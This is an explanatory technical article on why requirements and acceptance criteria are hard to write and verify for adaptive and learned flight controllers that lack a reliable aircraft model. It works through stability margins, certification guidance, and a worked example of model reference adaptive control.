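# Writing requirements and acceptance criteria for adaptive and learned flight controllers without a reliable aircraft model

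## How are requirements for a flight controller normally written and checked?

A flight controller turns commands from a pilot or an autopilot into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces, and is now almost always software. Most flight controllers use numbers that engineers chose on the ground. An adaptive flight controller changes some of those numbers during the flight, using measurements of how the aircraft responds. This makes it attractive for an aircraft that is hard to describe in advance or has been damaged. Such controllers date back to at least the 1960s in research and military programmes, but civil aviation has been slower to adopt them. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found none in any commercial aircraft.

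Before an aircraft enters service, someone has to state what its controller must do, and someone has to check that it does so. Both tasks rely on a plant model, a set of equations or a simulation that predicts how the aircraft will move when its controls move. When that model is missing or wrong, it is hard to write useful requirements and acceptance criteria for an adaptive or learned controller. Knowing how the work is done with a good model helps explain why.

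### A loop that holds a roll rate

Suppose a pilot moves the stick to command a roll of 20 degrees per second. A gyroscope measures the actual roll rate. The controller subtracts that measurement from the command and uses the difference, called the error, to set how far the ailerons (hinged surfaces near the wing tips) deflect. As the aircraft rolls faster, the error shrinks, and so does the deflection. Control engineers call the aircraft, with its actuators and sensors, the plant. The measurement returned to the controller is the feedback, and the circuit from controller to aircraft and back is a closed loop.

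A deliberately crude model of an invented aircraft shows the arithmetic. With *p* for the roll rate and δ for the aileron deflection,

dp/dt = −a·p + b·δ

where *a* expresses how strongly the air resists the roll and *b* how much roll acceleration each degree of aileron produces. The simplest controller sets δ = K·(p_cmd − p), where p_cmd is the commanded rate. K is the gain, the number that fixes how strongly the controller reacts to the error. Putting the second equation into the first gives

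dp/dt = −(a + b·K)·p + b·K·p_cmd

With a = 2, b = 10 and K = 0.8 (in degrees and seconds), the roll rate settles at 8/10 of the command. Real controllers remove the remaining error by adding a term that accumulates it over time. A larger K would bring the roll rate closer to the command, and faster. But the sensors, computer and actuators add a delay of, say, a tenth of a second in total, and a controller that reacts strongly to old information overcorrects. If K or the delay is large enough, the corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the motion instead of reducing it, and the aircraft rocks from side to side with growing amplitude.

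Stability margins measure the distance to that point. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers express it in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of two. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at unchanged gain, measured in degrees of one oscillation cycle. For the invented aircraft, the gain margin is 6.5 dB and the phase margin is 60 degrees, equivalent to a further 0.135 seconds of delay.

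### What the written requirements look like

A requirement needs an acceptance criterion, the measurable threshold that separates a pass from a fail. The US military specification for the flight control systems of piloted aircraft, *MIL-DTL-9490E, Detail Specification* (2008), contains many. An autopilot function that holds roll attitude must keep it within 1 degree in smooth air, and in turbulence the root-mean-square deviation may not exceed 10 degrees. For a 5-degree disturbance, the function must reach its smooth-air accuracy within 5 seconds of engagement, or 3 seconds in fighters and other highly manoeuvrable aircraft. The specification also sets a general minimum damping ratio of 0.3 for most automatic modes, at which each full cycle of an oscillation is about a seventh the size of the one before.

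These criteria concern the aircraft's response, so a flight-test crew can check them directly with recording equipment. A stability margin is different because it concerns whether the aircraft would stay stable if it had, for example, twice the gain or more lag.

The customary minimum of 6 dB and 45 degrees comes from an earlier edition of the same document, *MIL-F-9490D, Military Specification* (1975). It applies at normal operating speeds to motions between 0.06 Hz and the frequency at which the airframe first begins to bend. Above that frequency the minimum rises to 8 dB and 60 degrees, because models of a flexing structure are less accurate. Below 0.06 Hz it drops to 4.5 dB and 30 degrees. The limits apply to both increases and decreases, because an airframe that is unstable by itself can also go out of control if the gain is too low. The figures were based on the range that had worked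 on earlier aircraft, so they reflect a particular kind of aeroplane and a particular quality of model. With the customer's approval, a contractor could instead derive its own margins from the errors it expected, provided they were at least half the standard ones. SAE International's *AS94900A Vehicle Management Systems* (2018) has since succeeded the military specification.

The usual gain and phase margins each measure how much one of the two quantities can change before the control loop becomes unstable, with the other held fixed. *Closed Loop Stability and Robustness of a Tilt Wing VTOL*, on an aircraft that tilts its wing to take off vertically, describes a more rigorous framework called disk margins, which allows for simultaneous changes in both.

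Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Part 25, the US civil rules for large aeroplanes, describes stability through behaviour a pilot can demonstrate. For example, short-period oscillations must be "heavily damped", which usually means they die away within one cycle. The rules contain no values in decibels, but a civil manufacturer still computes stability margins as a standard way of showing that the design can tolerate errors.

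### From the aircraft down to the code

Authorities approve software, such as a roll-rate controller, only as part of a complete aircraft or engine (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). A requirement reaches the programmer through a chain of guidelines.

The process begins with a safety assessment under ARP4761, an SAE recommended practice. Analysts consider what would happen if each aircraft function were lost, worked incorrectly, or acted when it should not. An uncommanded hard roll just above the runway would prevent a safe landing, so it is classed as catastrophic. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and the condition must be "extremely improbable", which engineers customarily interpret as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, the next category down, and 10⁻⁵ for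 the category below that.

ARP4754, the companion practice for developing aircraft and systems, covers how to turn such findings into a design. (The main analyses of adaptive controllers refer to its 2010 edition, ARP4754A; SAE issued new editions of both practices in 2023.) For the roll example, the designers might add a backup computer and a limit on how far the controller can move the ailerons. They also give the function an assurance level based on how severe its failure would be. Then they write requirements for the software. Every few milliseconds, it must take the error, multiply it by the gain for the current flight condition, cap the result at the limit, and send it to the actuator.

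At this point, Rushby writes, engineers stop analysing the component for safety and demand that its implementation be correct with respect to its requirements. The guideline for this is DO-178C, which succeeded DO-178B in 2012. Software whose failure could be catastrophic belongs to Level A. DO-178B describes 66 objectives for reviews, tests, documents and traceability. All 66 apply at Level A, and 28 apply at Level D. DO-178B does not prescribe how to write a control law. The system engineers supply the requirements, which are assumed to be right.

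Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements are right for the intended use. If the specification allows a roll so abrupt that pilots overcontrol near the ground, the software can pass every verification test and the aircraft will still be dangerous. Rushby gives the example of fuel system software that pumps fuel between tanks exactly as its requirements state, while safety depends on whether the aircraft stays in balance and the engines keep running. He also reports that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, which validation is meant to catch. The terms are not used consistently. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, uses "software validation" for tests of the finished code against its requirements, which would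 be verification under ARP4754A.

### Where the aircraft model comes in

The plant model is easy to overlook in this chain because no single document is devoted to it. Designers first use it to choose the gain. K = 0.8 made sense only because *b* was 10. If each degree of aileron produced half as much acceleration on the real aircraft, the same controller would settle at two thirds of the commanded roll rate.

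The margins also come from the model. *MIL-F-9490D, Military Specification* measures them from the "nominal" gain and phase, which it defines as the contractor's best estimate or measurement at the time of the check. Flight tests can supply some of that, but at higher frequencies the margins are hard to observe in flight and the evidence is mostly analysis. Rushby's lecture slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, list differences in actuator performance, rivets, dents, paint, dirt and weight distribution as reasons why a model may not fit an individual aeroplane. Margins are meant to cover discrepancies of that size.

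These checks can miss an error in the aircraft model. Suppose the delay in the invented aircraft is really 0.15 seconds, not the 0.1 seconds in the model. The gain margin is then 3.4 dB and the phase margin 38 degrees, so the design fails both criteria. The documents would still report the 6.5 dB and 60 degrees calculated from the model, and every software test would still pass because the code has not changed.

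Testing also needs the model, because a test needs an expected result. For the code alone, this is easy to calculate. If the error is 5 degrees per second and the gain is 0.8, the output should be 4 degrees of aileron. For the whole system, the expected result is a motion of the aircraft, which only the model can predict before the first flight. Jacklin describes the usual progression of tests. Engineers start with a desktop simulation of the controller and aircraft, then add nonlinear aerodynamics and a flexible structure. Later they connect the real flight computer and cockpit controls, put a test pilot in a moving simulator, and finally fly the aircraft. DO-178B allows credit towards certification for high-fidelity simulation as well as for flight tests.

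The plan for the test flights also depends on the model. Engineers cannot fly every combination of speed, altitude, loading and configuration, so they fly a limited number of points and rely on the model in between. The military specification requires its margins at the most adverse centre of gravity and mass distribution, and engineers need a model to work out which loading that is. For the new generation of vertical take-off aircraft, EUROCAE's *Guidance on VTOL Flight Control Handling Qualities Verification* lists test manoeuvres meant to cover the different flight conditions. Writing such a list requires knowing in advance what those conditions are.

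### Gain scheduling

Aircraft change in flight, and conventional practice can handle changes that follow a known pattern. For example, aerodynamic forces grow with the square of the speed. If the invented aircraft doubles its speed at the same altitude, *b* rises from 10 to about 40, and the old gain of 0.8 would make the loop unstable. The designer therefore uses a gain of 0.2 at that speed.

Gain scheduling does this systematically. As Jacklin describes it, engineers design an ordinary controller, then work out sets of gains for a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations and store them in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the set that matches the current airspeed, altitude and configuration. At any one condition the controller is an ordinary one with constant gains, so its designers can compute its margins, simulate it and fly it there. However, according to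 Rushby, there are often as many as 30 schedules, each of which needs certification, and the controller also has to move or blend between them safely.

Jacklin calls gain scheduling partial adaptation. Wilkinson and colleagues class it as non-adaptive, which is more useful for certification. The gains change only with the variables that index the table, and someone has analysed every entry beforehand. If an aileron loses half its effect in flight, the computer still looks up the gain for a healthy one. Wilkinson and colleagues left scheduled controllers out of their study because the standard methods of DO-178 already suffice to verify them.

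### Adapting in flight and learning beforehand

An adaptive controller in the strict sense adjusts its parameters during operation according to how the aircraft responds. One common design, model reference adaptive control, uses a reference model, which is a mathematical description of the response the designer wants. The controller continually adjusts its gains to reduce the difference between that response and the measured one.

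Learning before flight differs from learning in flight, although both may use the same algorithms. Engineers train a function on data, check it, and fix its parameters before it enters service, which makes it a frozen model. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a fuel gauge by Goodrich and Barron Associates, in which a trained neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable weights) replaced a large lookup table. Once its weights were fixed, the network raised much the same concerns as a conventional gauge, except that it needed a special analysis to show that it would not behave unacceptably between the points tested. Its training data came from a high-fidelity model of the fuel system, so learning beforehand had not removed the need for a model. Aviation authorities are writing separate rules for learned functions of this kind.

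In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward over time. Engineers can train a controller this way in a simulator and freeze it before flight, or let it keep learning in the air.

Approval depends more on when a controller stops learning than on how it learns. Wilkinson and colleagues write that safety assurance assumes correct behaviour "can be specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation". A frozen function at least keeps the parameters it had in its last test, whereas a controller that adapts in flight may enter an emergency with gains that nobody has tested.

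## Why use an adaptive controller when the aircraft model is poor?

The usual argument for an adaptive controller starts with a damaged aircraft. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a 2005 NASA paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, gives the example of an aircraft that loses the use of an aileron but may still be flyable with its other control surfaces and its engines. To fly it automatically, a controller would have to learn how the working surfaces move the aircraft, perhaps in only a few seconds.

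Engineers also usually have little aerodynamic data for upsets, in which an aircraft reaches an attitude or speed outside normal service, such as flying upside down. Jacklin lists upset recovery, autonomous flight and munitions guidance among the uses of adaptive control that researchers were pursuing in 2008. Adaptive control had reached production munitions by 2016, when Wilkinson and colleagues reported that Boeing was using it for the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. A bomb carries no passengers, and Jacklin notes that the military may tolerate some failures in restricted airspace that would be unacceptable in civil aviation.

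Adaptation might also help an aircraft with nothing wrong with it. It could reduce the number of gain schedules and make flight more efficient by adjusting the trim to each aircraft. Rushby lists both motives, along with damage and unusual attitudes.

Some aircraft have never had a good model. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, describes drone manufacturers who develop their own avionics without the modelling that aerospace companies traditionally do to reduce risk. Some of their designs combine fixed wings with rotors, and the manufacturers do not understand the dynamics well from first principles. Nguyen thinks adaptive control could manage this uncertainty better than a fixed controller. He also considers the missing models a source of risk and a reason these aircraft are difficult to certify.

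### Why a schedule cannot list every kind of damage

To cover upsets, failed surfaces and structural damage, Jacklin writes, a gain schedule would need "infinite sets of conditions".

Even a coarse list of faults gets long quickly. Suppose an aircraft has eight control surfaces, and each can jam at one of ten angles or lose a quarter, a half or three quarters of its area. That makes 13 faults per surface, 104 single faults, and 4,732 combinations of faults on two surfaces. With 30 flight conditions, the table needs about 145,000 sets of gains in addition to the 30 for the intact aircraft, and it still doesn't cover damage to the wings, tail or engines.

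Interpolating between entries would shorten the table, but the computer would still have to select the right entry. Although it can measure airspeed and altitude, it has no instrument to detect the loss of a third of the left elevator or, to use Rushby's distinction, whether the broken piece came off cleanly or is still flapping. It would have to infer the damage from how the aircraft responds, which is already much of what an adaptive controller does.

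The case for adaptation does not extend to an ordinary flight envelope. Jacklin and colleagues warn that people sometimes propose learning systems where simpler technology would work better, and they recommend learning only where nobody can predict the dynamics. Wilkinson and colleagues write that adaptation may bring no benefit if engineers know the dynamics well across the whole operating range. In that case it may even make the aircraft less robust, particularly if the controller adjusts slowly.

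### Would a better aircraft be the answer?

For the two accidents that proponents of adaptive control often cite, Rushby argues that the preferred solution is a better aeroplane. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, and the crew steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the engines on each side. In 1994 a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder swung hard over. If an actuator might fail, Rushby would rather build in more fault tolerance. For upsets, he doubts that the primary controls need to change, and would prefer an outer loop that can perform aerobatic manoeuvres by sending commands to the ordinary controller.

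Another weakness of the Sioux City example is that the aircraft had no hydraulic pressure to move its control surfaces, so adjusting the gains for them would have achieved nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that, in general, an actuator failure can leave part of an aircraft's motion uncontrollable, which severely limits what adaptation can do. An adaptive controller could have helped only if the designers had also let it command the engines, which would have been a change to the aircraft.

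Rushby's objection is most convincing for known failures, because engineers can redesign a rudder once they know how it fails. Adaptive control might still help with failures that nobody has thought of, although confidence in the software is hardest to obtain for those cases. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, points out that a system for rare emergencies has to work correctly when needed and must not introduce new malfunctions the rest of the time.

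One might keep the adaptive controller switched off until the aircraft is in serious trouble. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby thinks an authority might relax its concerns about a controller that runs only when the aircraft may otherwise be doomed, but would then be extremely concerned about the mechanism that switches it on. He gives the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were recovering from a major upset in May 1997. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which the fault-detection system treated as implausible. The system reset a data bus, and the pilots lost their instruments when they most needed them. In his slides, Rushby says he thinks automatic switchover is impossible to certify and expects pilots would never use a manual switch. He is more hopeful in his paper, where he proposes a monitor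 that would trigger the switch when the assumptions behind the normal controller no longer hold.

Rushby does find a less dramatic use attractive, in which an adaptive controller improves the trim and reduces the number of schedules, while a simple conventional controller stands ready to take over if the aircraft approaches a safety limit. The conventional controller only has to be safe, so it needs fewer schedules than one that also has to fly well. But someone still has to know the aircraft well enough to design it. That knowledge is scarce for Nguyen's poorly modelled drones, and "build a better aircraft" does little to help because the drones may have nothing broken. Their makers could pay for a better model instead, so the case for adaptation depends on whether it is cheaper than modelling after including the cost of showing that it is safe.

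### An adaptive controller for one variable

Adaptive control began largely as a way to build autopilots for fast aircraft, as Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount. An early method from 1958, the MIT rule, moved each controller parameter in the direction that reduced the error. It could make the loop unstable, especially if there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Researchers then began to derive the adjustment rule from a proof of stability. The simplest version needs only one measured quantity *x*, such as the roll rate, and one control input *u*, such as the aileron deflection:

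dx/dt = a·x + b·u

The values of *a* and *b* are unknown, but *b* is known to be positive, so a positive deflection increases *x*. Unlike in the earlier roll equation, *a* has no minus sign in front of it, so a disturbance grows by itself if *a* is positive.

The designer chooses this reference model for the desired response:

dx_m/dt = −a_m·x_m + a_m·r

Here *r* is the command and a_m is a positive number that sets the speed of the response. With a_m = 4, x_m covers 63% of the distance to a new command in a quarter of a second. The control law has two gains, one for the measurement and one for the command:

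u = k_x·x + k_r·r

Putting this into the equation for the aircraft gives

dx/dt = (a + b·k_x)·x + b·k_r·r

This equals the reference model if k_x = −(a + a_m)/b and k_r = a_m/b. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the equations that define these ideal gains the matching conditions.

For an aircraft with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and a desired response with *a_m* = 4, the ideal gains are −2.5 and 2. If damage halves *b*, they become −5 and 4, which nobody could have written into a specification without knowing the damage.

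If the controller keeps the old gains after the damage, the aircraft follows dx/dt = −1.5·x + 2·r. It takes almost three times as long to settle, and it settles a third above the command. It would remain stable unless *b* fell below 0.4, a loss of four fifths of the control effect. In this example, then, moderate damage makes a fixed controller inaccurate and slow but not unstable.

An adaptive controller would instead adjust both gains by an adaptation law. With e = x − x_m for the tracking error, the law is

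dk_x/dt = −γ·e·x

dk_r/dt = −γ·e·r

where γ, the adaptation gain, is a positive number that sets how quickly the controller adapts. Suppose *x* and *r* are positive and *x* is above the reference. Both gains then fall, *u* falls with them, and *x* comes down because *b* is positive. If *b* were negative, the same adjustment would push *x* further up. This is why the designer has to know the sign of *b*, and why damage that reversed the effect of a control would defeat this controller.

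### The proof

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is never negative, it is zero only when all the errors are zero, and it never increases. Let d_x and d_r be the differences between the current gains and the ideal ones. The tracking error then follows

de/dt = −a_m·e + b·(d_x·x + d_r·r)

and the Lyapunov function is

V = ½·e² + (b/2γ)·(d_x² + d_r²)

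The ideal gains are constant as long as *a* and *b* are, so d_x and d_r change at the same rates as k_x and k_r. Differentiating V and putting in the adaptation law gives

dV/dt = −a_m·e² + b·e·(d_x·x + d_r·r) − b·e·(d_x·x + d_r·r) = −a_m·e²

The designer chooses the adaptation law so that the terms with the unknown gain errors cancel. The result holds even when *a*, *b* and the ideal gains are unknown.

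Since V cannot increase, the tracking error and the gain errors stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of a_m·e² over all future time is at most V's initial value. If the command is bounded, *e* cannot change arbitrarily fast, which rules out an endless series of ever briefer spikes. The tracking error must therefore go to zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the corresponding result for aircraft with several state variables (the quantities that describe the motion, such as roll rate and sideslip). Their result requires the controller to measure all of these variables.

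The proof assumes that ideal gains exist. With one state variable, they exist whenever *b* is not zero, but with several they may not. A damaged aircraft with several coupled motions may be unable to follow the reference model with any gains.

### How large the error can become

A tracking error that eventually goes to zero may first become large. V only limits *e* to at most the square root of twice V's starting value. If the damage occurs while the aircraft is tracking perfectly, the gain errors are 2.5 and −2, and with γ = 1 the limit is 3.2, which is more than three times a command of 1. The real error would be much smaller in most cases, but the proof does not establish this.

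One must know *b* to calculate even this loose limit. In *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) makes the same point about learning errors. Lyapunov theory can show that these errors are bounded, but the size of the bound depends on the system's real, detailed dynamics.

*Active Sampling-based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2017) gives an example in which an adaptive controller makes a second-order system follow a reference. The safety condition is that one state variable stays within 1 unit of the reference. A proof shows that the tracking error goes to zero, but it does not guarantee that the error stays within that limit along the way.

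### Why the gains may never become right

The proof also does not show that the gains reach their ideal values. Suppose the pilot of the damaged aircraft is holding a constant command of 1 when *b* drops from 2 to 1. At first *x* rises above the reference and both gains fall. Once *x* is back at 1, the error is zero and adaptation stops. Any two gains that add up to −1 will hold *x* there. Solving the equations shows that the gains end at about −2.77 and 1.77, whatever the value of γ. The ideal values are −5 and 4, so the second gain fell when it should have risen.

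Nothing looks wrong while the command is constant. When the pilot next moves the stick, the aircraft at first responds less than half as fast as the reference model, and the controller has to adapt again.

For the gains to converge, the aircraft has to move in enough different ways. The technical condition is persistent excitation. For this controller it means that there are two positive numbers, T and α, such that in every time window of length T, and for every pair of weights c₁ and c₂ whose squares add up to 1,

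∫ (c₁·x + c₂·r)² dt ≥ α

In other words, no fixed combination of *x* and *r* may stay at or near zero. A constant command does not meet this condition because *x* settles at *r*, so *x* − *r* stays at zero. If the command is a sine wave with a period of about 1.6 seconds and the aircraft follows the reference model, *x* lags *r* by an eighth of a cycle and has 71% of its amplitude. No fixed combination of the two signals then stays at zero, so the controller can distinguish the effects of its two gains.

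Annaswamy and Fradkov describe persistent excitation as necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge. They stress that good tracking does not require it, and they regard this as an advantage because the controller can be safe before it has learned anything accurately. It also means that a tester cannot treat good tracking as evidence that the gains are right for the next manoeuvre.

Engineers can choose a more varied command. *Memory-Based Data-Driven MRAC Architecture Ensuring Parameter Convergence* (2016) gives the standard condition that the reference signal must be "sufficiently rich", which in practice means that it contains enough different frequencies. Meeting this condition still does not determine how quickly the gains converge. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (2015) shows that the amount of excitation in the aircraft's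 own motion can depend on the size of the initial errors, so engineers cannot simply infer it from the excitation in the reference model and quote a single convergence rate for all starting conditions.

A rich command is undesirable in service because it shakes an aircraft that is flying well. Jacklin notes that an added excitation signal improves learning but worsens steady performance. Without that signal, the inputs hardly change once control is good, and an algorithm that estimates the effect of the controls may relate tiny control changes to sensor noise. Jacklin and colleagues report that the estimates then tend towards zero if learning continues. Designers can instead switch learning off when the error is small, but Jacklin and colleagues consider both this and adding excitation very difficult to verify analytically.

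Some newer controllers also use recorded data. The 2017 example above used concurrent learning, in which the parameter estimates converge without persistent excitation. But data recorded before the damage would not describe the damaged aircraft, so the controller would also need a way to identify and discard it. Work on the problem continues, for instance in *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026).

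There is also no general guarantee of how long learning will take. In 2005, Jacklin and colleagues knew of no method that could ensure convergence within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the dynamics. Nguyen repeated in 2018 that no analytical or formal method existed for verifying convergence to the correct solution in a given time. More complicated learning algorithms can also settle on the wrong solution, because they may reach values from which any small change increases the error, even though much better values exist elsewhere. The solution they reach depends on their starting values, and a controller that restarts in flight will not always start from the same ones.

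### What noise and delay do

The derivation assumes perfect measurements, no delay, constant *a* and *b*, and a control surface that can move as far as the controller requires. The last assumption can fail in the worked example. A sudden command of 1 requires the deflection to change by 2 on the intact aircraft and by 4 on the damaged one. If the surface stops at 3, the damaged aircraft cannot follow the reference model even with ideal gains.

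Sensor noise can destabilize the aircraft more gradually. Suppose the command and the reference are both zero, and the sensor reads *x* plus noise. The measured error then equals the measured *x*, and the adaptation law multiplies the two, so k_x changes at a rate of −γ times a square. That rate is never positive, so noise keeps making k_x more negative, even if it was already ideal. In the equations without delay, this does no harm because a more negative k_x only makes the loop more stable. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, however, the intact aircraft becomes unstable when k_x passes about −7.5, three times its ideal value.

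Control engineers call this parameter drift. Nguyen shows that it can also occur with an outside disturbance, where the adaptive parameter grows without limit even though the disturbance and the control signal stay bounded. The error limit from the proof is inversely proportional to the square root of γ, so raising γ to 100 would reduce it from 3.2 to 0.32. But Nguyen notes that a large adaptation gain also reduces the delay the loop can tolerate, and Jacklin reports that it often makes the tracking error oscillate rapidly. Engineers usually have to look for a compromise in high-fidelity simulation, which requires a good model of the aircraft.

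Annaswamy and Fradkov date the recognition of these problems to the early 1980s, when researchers found that disturbances and unmodelled dynamics could make both gradient rules and rules derived from Lyapunov functions fail. Later methods either rely on persistent excitation or modify the adaptation law. They can keep the signals bounded, with errors proportional to the size of the disturbance, but they no longer guarantee that the error goes to zero.

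### Direct, indirect and L1 designs

The controller derived above is a direct design, because it adjusts the gains themselves. An indirect design estimates *a* and *b* from the aircraft's response and then calculates the gains from the matching conditions. The estimates have a physical meaning, so engineers can compare them with what they know about the aircraft, but the formula divides by *b*, so an estimate close to zero produces very large gains. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the method works only if the observed response reveals the characteristics that matter. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches. L1 adaptive control, a newer method, aims to let the controller adapt quickly without the usual loss of stability margin, and its proponents claim guaranteed robustness. In many flight applications, a fixed controller supplies most of the control command, and the adaptive part adds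 a correction when the aircraft departs from the reference model.

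## Why does a missing model make it hard to say what to verify against?

The adaptation law derived above takes only a few lines of code, and an engineer can state exactly what each line should compute. Stating in advance what the controller will have learned by the time the aircraft needs it, and whether that will be right, is much harder. Civil certification depends on such advance knowledge, and *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) cites this dependence in explaining why adaptive software faces serious barriers. The survey, which Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies carried out for NASA, sorts adaptive and intelligent algorithms by approach and identifies the certification gaps for each. Their conference paper of the same title also proposes strategies that may make it possible to overcome the difficulties.

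### Where the software guidance becomes harder to follow

In 2008 Jacklin summarised DO-178B under 25 topics and marked the ones that are harder to satisfy for adaptive software than for ordinary flight software. He found no special difficulty with 19 of the 25, including source code, coding standards, problem reports and the safety assessment, although he notes that the safety assessment becomes more complex.

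The six harder items are the performance requirements, the software requirements (including those that developers derive from them), the verification plan, the test cases and procedures, the life-cycle data, and the overall plan for certification. The first four concern what the controller must do and how to check it. Jacklin attributes the difficulty with the life-cycle data and the certification plan partly to those four, and partly to the lack of established design and test procedures for adaptive systems. He combined similar topics in his summary, so six out of 25 doesn't measure the amount of extra work.

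Errors in an ordinary controller's requirements usually come from leaving out an important test condition. For an adaptive controller, Jacklin writes, the requirements may be "only notionally known". For example, everyone might agree that the controller should recover from wing damage but be unable to say how much damage, how quickly it should recover, or how far the aircraft may roll in the meantime.

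It may not even be clear when the controller should be running. Jacklin suggests that a controller the pilot has to switch on might qualify for a lower safety category, as an aid to the pilot. He points to a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus aircraft with a wings-level button, which can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. But the button was approved as an autopilot function, so it isn't a precedent for learning in flight. And if Rushby is right that pilots would never use a manual switch, a lower category would not help much.

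Under DO-178B, developers should define the tests and pass/fail criteria before they write any code. But engineers tend to find workable gains for adaptive controllers by trial and error in simulation, so they have no predefined values to test against. Jacklin writes that they also tend not to record failed attempts, and so lose life-cycle data needed for certification.

### A test result that depends on the flight so far

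In the worked example, the adaptive controller's output for a measured value *x* of 0.5 and a command *r* of 1 depends on its current gains. The output is 0.75 with the ideal gains for the intact aircraft, −2.5 and 2, and 1.5 with the ideal gains for the damaged aircraft, −5 and 4. If the aircraft is damaged while the pilot holds a constant command, the gains drift to about −2.77 and 1.77, and the output is 0.39. The same code works correctly in all three cases, so the tester cannot write down a single expected result for these inputs.

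Wilkinson and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty in applying DO-178B. They write that the exact state of the system has evolved through learning and is "unobservable, and, therefore, unknown". That is too strong if it refers to the numbers in the computer, because engineers can record the gains in flight and set them to any value in a laboratory. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves note in an appendix that their example controller is deterministic once all the initial conditions, including the learned values, are given.

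A tester can therefore load gains of −2.77 and 1.77 and check that the output is 0.39. The tester can check the learning step the same way. If the tracking error is 0.1 and the adaptation gain is 1, k_x should fall by 0.05 per second. Checking the code against its equations this way can work as well as it does for a fixed controller.

Without a model of the aircraft, engineers cannot predict which gains an adaptive controller will have in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues write that predicting an adaptive system's performance requires knowing its learning history. That history includes every command and gust, and how the aircraft responded to each. Predicting those responses takes a model. Even with a perfect model, engineers would have to decide which of the countless possible flights to simulate. If nothing resets the gains, two aircraft that left the factory with identical software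 could have different gains a month later.

A second controller cannot easily supply the missing expected result either. Engineers often guard against software errors by running two programs that calculate the same quantity by different methods and comparing their outputs. Jacklin points out that two different adaptive programs could bring the aircraft to the same final state by different routes, so their outputs might not be comparable along the way. Two copies of one program would produce matching outputs from the same inputs, but they would also contain the same mistakes.

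### Too many gains to test one by one

The gains of an adaptive controller can take infinitely many values, even within a restricted range. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that no review, test or conventional analysis can feasibly show that the system meets all its requirements for every value. A computer stores only a finite number of values, but two gains stored as 32-bit numbers still have up to 18 billion billion combinations. For a small neural network with 20 weights, testing every combination of just ten values per weight would take about three million years at a million tests per second.

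However, this argument alone would also count against ordinary autopilots, which authorities approve even though airspeed takes infinitely many values too. Testers deal with this by dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups of values that the software treats the same way. Suppose a fixed controller multiplies the error by 0.8 and limits the result to 20 degrees of aileron. Errors of up to 25 degrees per second then form one class and larger errors another, and a few tests in each class and at the boundary are enough. Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised, to find parts they have missed.

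According to Wilkinson and colleagues, nobody knew of an equivalent of either technique for learned states. Ordinary code coverage does not help because a few tests can run every line of the adaptation law while trying almost none of the gains it could produce.

In the worked example, the tester cannot divide the constant values of k_x into a stable class and an unstable one without knowing *b*. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop on the intact aircraft is stable for any constant k_x between about −7.5 and −0.5. If damage halves *b*, the range becomes about −15 to −1. A gain of −10 is therefore stable only on the damaged aircraft, and a gain of −0.7 only on the intact one. A short calculation gives the boundaries for either aircraft once *b* is known, so not knowing *b* is a greater obstacle than the infinite number of values.

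These ranges also assume that the gain stays constant. Jacklin writes that gain and phase margins have no meaning for a system whose gains keep changing. He allows that engineers might calculate such quantities in flight while the controller is in a steady state, or in simulation, one point at a time. The results would describe the loop at that moment, but not how the gains would change afterward.

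Engineers can search for unstable combinations of parameters instead of testing every combination. Jacklin describes RASCLE, a tool in use at NASA's Langley Research Center, which connects to a simulation of the aircraft and finds the direction in which changing the parameters reduces stability fastest. By following that direction, it can find unstable combinations in far fewer runs than a full grid would need. This is a good way to find faults, but failing to find any does not prove there are none.

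### What it means to have learned correctly

Requiring the controller to learn the right values, to within some tolerance, in a set time makes sense only if there is exactly one set of right values. Jacklin considers evidence of such learning the most important part of any acceptable verification plan for an adaptive controller.

For example, an artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, might multiply each of six inputs by a weight and add up the results. Working out the six weights requires the correct output for at least six sets of inputs, none of which is a combination of the others. This is impossible when sensors measure the same thing, such as two accelerometers on a wing that register the same acceleration.

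A neuron with only those two inputs, whose output should be three times the acceleration, gives the right answer with weights of 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 10 and −7. In the earlier example of a constant command, a more varied flight would have let the controller distinguish the effects of its gains, but here no manoeuvre will help as long as the sensors agree. A tester therefore can't check whether the weights are within 10% of their true values, because no single pair of weights is the true one.

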